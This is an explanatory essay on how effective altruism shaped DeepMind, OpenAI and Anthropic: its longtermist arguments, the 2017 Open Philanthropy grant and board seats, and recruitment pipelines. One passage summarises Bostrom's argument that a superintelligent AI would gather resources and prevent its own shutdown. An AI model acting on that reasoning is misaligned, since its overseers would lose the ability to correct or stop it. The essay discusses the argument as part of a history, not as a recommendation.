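# Effective altruism and the leadership of AI labs, before and after the OpenAI firing of November 2023

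## What effective altruism is and why it took up the risk from AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It developed around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its early work concerned global poverty. Over the next decade it came to treat the risk of human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence as a leading cause. People with ties to the movement helped to found, fund, govern and staff OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a less direct influence on Google DeepMind. These are three of the "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable AI models. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost the fight that followed. Many AI developers turned against the movement, and leaders of the labs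 began to disown its name.

### From a drowning child to a movement

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer defended the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle applies regardless of distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. It also applies even when millions of others could help and don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that spending the money on clothes one doesn't need is wrong.

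That leaves open which charity should get the money. Eight friends in the finance industry tried to answer this in their spare time and found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and took up the search full-time, as GiveWell's *Our Story* recounts. In Oxford the philosopher Toby Ord, inspired by Singer's work, decided to give away a large part of his income. He and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The group had 23 members at the start and more than 4,000 ten years later (Giving What We Can, 2019).

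In early 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their work. The two Oxford groups wanted a shared legal body so that they could hire staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name. They chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. Large-scale funding came through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell produced the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (described in its *About Us*), which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving.

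*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes EA as an intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical project of acting on the findings. The definition does not include Singer's duty to help others. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no requirement of sacrifice in the definition.

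### The argument that led from poverty to AI

The movement took up the risk from AI, which that definition does not mention, by combining four ideas: impartial concern, expected value, a test for comparing problems, and longtermism.

Impartial concern is Singer's point that a life counts the same wherever the person lives. Expected value is a rule for comparing certain and uncertain options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this rule, a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as the certainty of solving a tenth of it, and a project that will probably fail can be worth more than a proven programme if its success would do enough good.

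For choosing between problems, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a formula, which the organisation developed from Coefficient Giving's work:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of it that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is how far one more dollar goes towards that doubling, so it falls as a field gets more resources. The guide puts world spending at about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming, which makes the second problem over a thousand times more neglected. The reason for using numbers is that people judge scale badly by intuition. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites a study in which people would pay about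 as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person can make a problem look more pressing by redrawing its boundaries.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, counts future people when measuring a problem's "scale". If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the moral difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all later generations from existing.

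Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated that loss in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length are possible. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. He uses "existential risk" for anything that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

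*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) asks how a society should spend its money, and compares preventing malaria with reducing the risk from AI. Suppose the society has $1 billion. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the money would save 250,000 people from malaria. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The money would then cut the risk by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the lowest of the paper's three estimates, the expected gain is 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 100,000, or a billion lives, which is 4,000 times as many as the bednets would save.

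Greaves and MacAskill run the same sum for asteroids and pandemics. In lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100:

| Use of the money | If 10<sup>14</sup> lives are to come | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
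| Reducing risk from AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI is the only row that beats bednets in every column, but its inputs have the weakest evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the effects of AI safety work, meaning research and policy intended to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The 1% is their own estimate. They also argued that the problem was neglected, which is less true now. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on it, and it spent under $30 million a year.

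On the cautious numbers above, the case depends almost entirely on people who don't exist yet. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk saves 80,000 of them in expectation, fewer than the same money would save through bednets. But if the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that the paper cites, the same spending saves four million people alive today, assuming the catastrophe would have killed everyone. So someone who thinks the danger is large can reach the same priority without being a longtermist.

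### The trouble with tiny probabilities

The standard objection is that expected value lets tiny probabilities of huge stakes outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. If Bostrom's larger estimates of the number of future lives have even a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more, in expectation, than saving a billion lives.

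Greaves and MacAskill reply that any consistent rule against such gambles must at some point require turning down an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a minuscule drop in the odds, which seems just as hard to accept. They also doubt that the odds are so small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and one in 100,000 is ten times that. This second reply works better for governments and billionaires than for ordinary donors. If it takes $10 billion to cut the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively favor expected value, but they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

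Other critics dispute the numbers used in the calculation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. This can happen when an estimate leaves out the risk in later centuries. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about five centuries and is very unlikely to reach the astronomical future. Multiplying a high risk by a vast future therefore makes sense only if the danger is temporary and a civilisation that survives the next century or so is fairly safe afterwards. Many longtermists believe this, but it is an extra premise.

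### What came from the rationalists and from Bostrom

These calculations all assume that AI could cause a catastrophe. The arguments that it could came largely from the rationalist community, whose interest in AI did not begin with charity. That community formed online and in the Bay Area around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Effective altruists adopted this worry, along with the rationalists' habits of attaching probabilities to beliefs, revising them as evidence comes in, and distrusting gut feeling about large numbers.

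Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the danger at length. In Greaves and MacAskill's summary of this line of argument, a machine with human-level intelligence could design better versions of itself and soon far exceed humans in virtually every domain. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so the machine would have a reason to gather resources and prevent its shutdown. Humans would be an obstacle and, being so much less capable, would probably lose. This could happen even if the goal were not hostile, as in Bostrom's toy example of a system that tries to maximise the number of paperclips. A sceptic can doubt several steps of the argument, such as that self-improvement would be quick or that such a system would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

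Greaves and MacAskill also fear that an authoritarian state might build such a system first and use it to entrench its rule permanently. Anyone who took that seriously had a reason to care about who was building AI as well as how it was built.

The effective altruism (EA) and rationalist communities share many members but differ in emphasis. An answer to the question *Why should EA care about rationality (and vice-versa)?* on the rationalist forum LessWrong describes rationality as being about how to think clearly and EA as being about how to do as much good as possible. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *EA cares too little for accuracy or what’s really important*, thinks effective altruists value truth because it helps them do good, while rationalists value truth most and doing good somewhat less.

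Interest in AI was part of effective altruism's beginnings, rather than only a later addition to a movement about poverty. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, traces EA to at least four overlapping communities that converged between 2008 and 2012, and the people around Yudkowsky and Bostrom were part of that convergence. The phrase "effective altruism" had already appeared in 2003 on a wiki for enthusiasts of superintelligent AI, in an entry that ranked work on that technology above a gift to an AIDS foundation.

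### How a movement reaches a company, and who belongs to it

A movement can influence a company through ideas, money, board seats and recruits. The influence of ideas is the hardest to trace. Greaves and MacAskill count Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the researchers worried about superintelligence, and they cite work of his from 2008, three years before EA had its name. A founder's fear of AI is therefore poor evidence of the movement's influence. Funders can ask for something in return for their money, which is easier to trace because grants and investments leave records. A board seat gives the most direct power, at least formally, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. Recruits influence a company more slowly, through what they build, whom they hire and what they refuse to do. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy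 to Trump's AI villain*, report that many adherents have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety.

To trace this history, one must decide who counts as an effective altruist, and there is no membership list. Giving What We Can has members, but someone can sign its pledge, give everything to malaria charities and think the fear of AI absurd. It is also possible to spend a career on AI safety and dislike the movement. MacAskill notes that EA has no official definition and describes it as something people do, without required beliefs. Surveys of the community reach only those who choose to answer, and even they disagree on basics. Of 1,843 respondents in 2017, 56.5% thought of EA as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity.

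Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good example of the difficulty. He says he is not part of the movement. But according to an AFP overview in The Standard, GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky is his former roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him. "EA-linked" is a safer description for such cases. It means a person has a documented tie to the movement, such as a job, a grant, a board seat or a pledge, whatever they call themselves.

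The movement's standing also involves both the reputation of the label "effective altruist" and a model of corporate governance. The label's reputation suffered badly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal champion of EA, went to prison for fraud. That fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Under the governance model, people with no financial stake in a lab hold power over it for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit board was one version, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors, is another. A person could think such arrangements unworkable and still admire the movement or share its fears about AI.

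Worry about the risk from AI has lately become more respectable, even as the reputation of the effective altruism label has declined. In September 2026, while Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name, Nolan and Forlini reported a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

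## 2010 to 2020: founders, grants and board seats at DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, about a year before effective altruism got its name. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do, and believed it might be very dangerous. Many rationalists shared that belief, as did many transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. DeepMind found its first backers in the same circle. The charity side of what became effective altruism had not yet taken up AI. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a later GiveWell overview, opens by noting that the organization had "not previously examined" the topic.

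### DeepMind's first backers

Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and won a C$10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky founded. He met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, according to TIME, and went on to lead DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. In a 2011 interview, he gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

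The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody knew how a human-level AI would work, so an abstract study of its safety would be "very shaky". Someone who accepts this can see AI's danger as a reason to build it, since only a working system will show what needs to be made safe. Legg also feared that wider concern could backfire if companies and governments began to "secretly panic" and race one another.

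Hassabis needed an investor who would pay for research with no product in sight. Metz, Weise and colleagues report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Yudkowsky introduced him to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, spent a year preparing for a meeting at Thiel's house and planned to win his attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which bought nearly half the company, according to Blockworks. About two years later Hassabis met Elon Musk, who said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

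Metz and colleagues describe Yudkowsky as a leader of people who called themselves rationalists "or, in later years, effective altruists". Effective altruism hardly existed as a movement in 2010, so it did not help DeepMind get started, but people who later joined or inspired it did.

The best example is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made a fortune from Skype. He doubted that AI was a threat until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) gives his reason for then investing in AI companies: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." Founders who get money from a worried investor don't have to take it from an indifferent one, and the worried investor may get a say in what they do. Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but by his own account his fund missed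 the first round of investment, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, so he can't have displaced much money. Any influence he had came from his board seat and from talking to the founders. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". By 2018 the organisers of EA Global, the movement's main conference, were introducing him as someone who had "been an effective altruist for many years".

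### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then large companies began to bid for AI researchers. In 2012 Google paid $44 million to hire the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Hassabis decided he had to sell.

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Efrati, who broke the news in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014), put the price at more than $500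 million and described the board's job as ensuring that nobody abused the technology. The founders' decision to turn down more money for these terms is good evidence that they meant what they said about the danger.

The terms of the sale achieved less than DeepMind's founders had hoped. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk attended, but Google owned all of DeepMind and he had no further control over it. Within months he had helped to set up a rival, OpenAI. In 2017 the Guardian published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* DeepMind's founders had wanted outside oversight, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later would, but they tried to secure it through a contract with the company that was buying them outright.

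### Puerto Rico, Musk and the start of OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a conference in Puerto Rico. The attendees included Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. In the podcast episode *The Scouts*, a speaker recalls that the two groups had rarely talked to each other and that each thought the other crazy or reckless. Some AI researchers also feared that talk of danger would hurt their funding. The conference made the worry easier for AI researchers to discuss.

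At his birthday party that July, Musk argued late into the night with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who was then running a startup incubator. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in late 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk wanted his own lab because he thought Page was wrong and was angry at losing DeepMind.

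That same summer Musk sat on a panel about AI risk with Bostrom at EA Global, held at Google's campus in California. His appearance helped make AI a prominent topic within effective altruism, but it is little evidence of why he founded OpenAI, because he had started worrying about AI about three years earlier, after lunch with Hassabis. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

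Some of the people most worried about AI disliked OpenAI's emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible so that no single company or government would control it. They objected that if a powerful system is dangerous in careless or hostile hands, wide distribution increases the danger. Open Philanthropy took this objection seriously. When it later explained its grant to OpenAI, its sources included *Should AI Be Open?*, a critical essay from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex.

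### The grant of 2017

Effective altruist funding reached OpenAI more than a year after the lab opened. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support over three years, or $10 million a year. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists the same sum. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director.

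Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership with OpenAI and the chance to help shape how it handled safety. Open Philanthropy was looking for a lab outside universities and government that was openly trying to build "transformative AI", was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria, though Vicarious, a more secretive company, might. It reasoned that much of the technical safety research would have to happen at such labs. They could also make the subject respectable, and they would have a voice in policy if transformative AI looked close.

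Much of the argument was about timing. If transformative AI was many decades away, there would be time to build up a field of safety researchers, but if it came within 20 years, the few leading labs, probably including OpenAI, would matter far more than any organisation that only studied risk. Open Philanthropy also thought plans reaching ten or more years ahead were unreliable, and preferred a close relationship with OpenAI that would let it react to events. Following the movement's usual expected-value reasoning, it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

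Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend), close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded. OpenAI's wish to spread AI widely was no longer an obstacle, since its more recent statements had allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secret. Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

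Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was large for AI safety. Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI, puts all funding for EA-backed AI safety research at an average of under $50 million a year from 2014 to 2020. The grant's share of OpenAI's funding is less clear. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere and was comfortable with the share it was providing, but gave no figure. OpenAI's first backers, including Musk, had promised up to $1 billion, of which $30 million is 3%, but much of that money never came. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which makes the grant about a fifth of all donations. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant.

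### Ties between the funder and the lab

Open Philanthropy disclosed near the end of its write-up that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the right labs to approach, a view that rested "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, so they may have helped to form the judgement that their own employer deserved the money. The judgement was defensible, given what the two labs went on to do, and Open Philanthropy talked to other labs and safety organisations before deciding. But it described no recusal by Karnofsky or other step to limit the effect of these ties, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.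 Critics within effective altruism have since cited the passage as a reason for outsiders to re-examine decisions that Karnofsky and Christiano took part in.

Amodei's connection to the movement predated both the grant and OpenAI. Daniela Amodei has recalled that he was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008, when it had barely started, and he later wrote a guest post for its blog. He was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Tallinn met him through Yudkowsky's institute, according to Semafor. After Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI, Tallinn saw him regularly and offered to pay for safety research there, but did not end up giving OpenAI any money.

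Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in 2017. They wrote on their wedding website that they were both "excited about effective altruism". Her later remarks about the movement are much less enthusiastic.

These ties make it hard to separate the movement's influence on OpenAI from OpenAI's influence on the movement. Amodei advised the funder about AI while he worked for the lab, and the funder then sent Amodei's housemate to help govern the lab. Some of these relationships have lasted. Christiano, who later worked on AI standards for the US government, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

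### How McCauley and Toner joined the board

At the end of 2018 OpenAI had seven directors, whom Loeber lists in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked at the lab. The others were Karnofsky; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Sue Yoon, who worked in technology; and Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur.

Nobody has established who proposed Tasha McCauley. Loeber searched for when and how she joined and found no source, and the rationalist writer Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that he wasn't sure how she got her seat. By 2022 she was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. "EA-linked" therefore fits her, but this does not show that Open Philanthropy or Karnofsky put her on OpenAI's board.

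Helen Toner's route to the board is clearer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife had helped to start Anthropic. In September of that year OpenAI (2021) announced that Toner would become a director. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Loeber guesses that Karnofsky endorsed her as his replacement, which is plausible because she had worked for his organisation and arrived as he left. In the announcement Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". Two years later Toner and McCauley both voted to remove Altman.

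### What the seat could change

Critics of the grant often say that Open Philanthropy bought a board seat, and the record mostly supports their description of the transaction. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI first approached it about funding safety research, and that it responded by proposing this grant, which came with the seat. A defender writing as one of the funders, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, remembers a more relaxed exchange, in which Altman invited them to join and would not have minded a refusal. The defender also says that new organisations often give their largest early backers a place on the board.

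It is unclear how much influence Open Philanthropy got for its money. At the end of 2018, Karnofsky had one of the board's seven votes. He could raise questions, make introductions and help oversee safety work, but he needed to persuade other directors to set OpenAI's direction, and three of them ran the lab day to day. While he was on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit company, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and released GPT-3, the large language model whose development Amodei led. There is no sign that Karnofsky stopped any of this, and he may not have wanted to.

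A more telling case came near the end of Karnofsky's time on the board. Amodei, by then his brother-in-law, disliked the commercial direction of the Microsoft deal. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, failed, and left to found Anthropic. The researchers did not get their way despite Amodei's close ties to a director, though Metz and colleagues do not report how Karnofsky responded.

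Karnofsky's defenders make modest claims about his influence. One, writing as a funder, says he was "holding space" for safety and governance concerns and urging the other leaders to spend time on them, but admits that it is hard to show what any single director changed. According to a second-hand report, an Open Philanthropy researcher believed that his board seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. If the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot check the answer, which makes it hard to test claims that the seat had a large influence or none.

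The seat had its clearest effect after Karnofsky gave it up. If he did help to choose Toner, the grant led indirectly to one of the four votes against Altman in 2023, which nobody had planned in 2017. That vote was a use of formal power, unlike the weekly visits and friendly persuasion that Open Philanthropy had described.

### Whether the grant sped up the race

The more serious criticism is that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was meant to make AI safer, helped AI arrive sooner. OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, so critics who say Open Philanthropy helped create the lab are wrong. A stronger argument is that without the grant, OpenAI might have had less money for experiments or accepted a worse deal from investors, and either could have slowed it down. Critics also ask why OpenAI would have given away a board seat, which seems valuable, if it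 had easier options.

One of these critics compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. A lab with only the grant's $30 million could make 30 draws, giving it a 26% chance of at least one success. If the lab could already pay for 100 draws, 30 more would raise its chance from about 63% to about 73%. If it could already pay for 1,000, they would add almost nothing. So the grant mattered a good deal if OpenAI had only the donations it actually received, but hardly at all if the promised billion was really available.

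The defender who wrote as a funder rejected the comparison, arguing that investors back a research lab because they like its story and see small signs of progress, so OpenAI did not need one spectacular result to survive. In the defender's view, without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner, or its other donors would have given more. The defender hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed things down by taking part, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up. This is an interested party's judgement about what would have happened without the grant, but Microsoft's investment two years later suggests that OpenAI could find money when it needed it.

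Karnofsky answered the criticism in 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about OpenAI. He said the grant was meant partly to help with the lab's governance "at a crucial early time", and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall.

The argument about the $30 million can distract from the work of safety-minded researchers at OpenAI itself. *Gods and Demons* traces several of the lab's commercial breakthroughs to projects that began as AI safety work. These included scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. Large language models that combined the two made OpenAI a commercial success, and many of the people who had worked on them for safety reasons felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. Amodei's work on GPT-3 probably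 did more to speed up the field than anything Open Philanthropy paid for.

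## 2014 to 2023: how the movement sent people to work at AI labs

Dario Amodei was already an AI researcher when he began advising Open Philanthropy, but many of those who later went from effective altruism to the labs started out as students. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) illustrates the usual route with an imagined computer science undergraduate at an American university. The student worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds web forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future. The student decides on a career reducing the risks, takes a job building large language models at a technology company, and spends spare time reading about how to make those models safer. People within the movement have argued for years about whether careers like this one reduce the danger or add to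 it.

### From a campus group to a lab

A newcomer may first hear about effective altruism through an example from global health rather than AI. An interviewee in 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, explains the movement by comparing two ways to help blind people. In 2013 it cost about $40,000 to train a guide dog for one American, and less than $20 to pay for surgery in Africa that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease. The price of one dog could save 2,000 people from blindness. Someone who accepts this reasoning has agreed to distrust their feelings about where help should go, which makes it easier to take the arguments about AI seriously.

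Reading groups and online courses then taught those arguments, though not always well. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post first drafted in December 2022, warned that many organisers had no expertise in AI, and that some participants came to believe in the risk without hearing strong counterarguments.

The next step is often 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation. People find it through its articles and podcast, and some then have a free call with an adviser, who suggests options and makes introductions. One client recalls on 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* that an adviser introduced them to the chief of staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit, who encouraged them to apply for a new post they had missed on the job boards. They had the job within weeks. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which lists vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind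 alongside posts at nonprofits and in government. The EA Global conferences have a fair where organisations meet possible recruits.

Few people can go straight from a reading group to a research job at a lab, so fellowships provide a step in between. The best known is MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22 and gives aspiring safety researchers a mentor and a project. Some cohorts also meet lab staff, and one visited DeepMind's London offices in 2024. In one review of over 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

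The equivalent for policy work was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford University in 2021 and set out to build a worldwide community of researchers. Jade Leung worked there before she led OpenAI's governance team.

Much of the money for this came from Coefficient Giving. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists MATS and two similar programmes, the Astra Fellowship and LASR Labs, among those it funds, and says they produce some of the best technical talent in AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Having given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it therefore also paid for much of the route people took to OpenAI and its rivals. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave some computer science professors enough money to skip a semester's teaching and do safety research instead. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher, told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and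 the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the professors regarded the money as just another grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's way in and out

Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was a philosophy graduate student who worked at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two small research groups with ties to effective altruism. He joined OpenAI as a policy researcher in 2022. He left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI.

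OpenAI was then using financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry, and he kept the equity. He later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity within a few years.

The first long film on 80,000 Hours' new YouTube channel, released in 2025, was about *AI 2027*, a warning by Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. According to the forum thread *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an academic who followed the film's links to the organisation's job board found that three of the top five vacancies were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

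He is well known because he left so publicly, so his career is weak evidence about the many people who stayed. But it does show that a safety-minded employee may have more influence after leaving, when they can say publicly what they could previously tell only colleagues.

### How many people went

The movement seldom counted how many people it sent to AI labs. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that its advisers held three times as many one-on-one calls in 2022 as in 2020, and that clicks on job board vacancies had also tripled, but both figures measure interest rather than hiring. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* says the organisation has reported more than 3,000 significant changes of career plan, but that total covers every cause it has worked on, and people may change their plans without getting a new job. 80,000 Hours (2025) also cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which members of the community named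 the organisation as a major influence on their involvement and impact. The survey is voluntary, and the finding gives no number for those who work on AI.

Training programmes kept closer track of their alumni. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, were working full-time in AI safety. The analysis estimates the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme.

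The figure for MATS is higher. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, and 46% of them (72 people) replied. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents said they worked on AI alignment or control, or did alignment research independently. People whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer such a survey. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents had gone into alignment, and 90% if all of them had.

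Most of these alumni may never have worked at a lab. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that about five months after the programme, 61% of a later group were working full-time on AI safety and a third were doing independent research.

Some alumni went to labs to make AI more capable. MATS lists three whose work it counted as capabilities research, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and it strongly affects how capable the model becomes. The survey's statistics include only one of the three, about 1.4% of the 72 alumni covered, because the other two replied later. Alumni who had moved from safety to capabilities might also have been less willing to respond.

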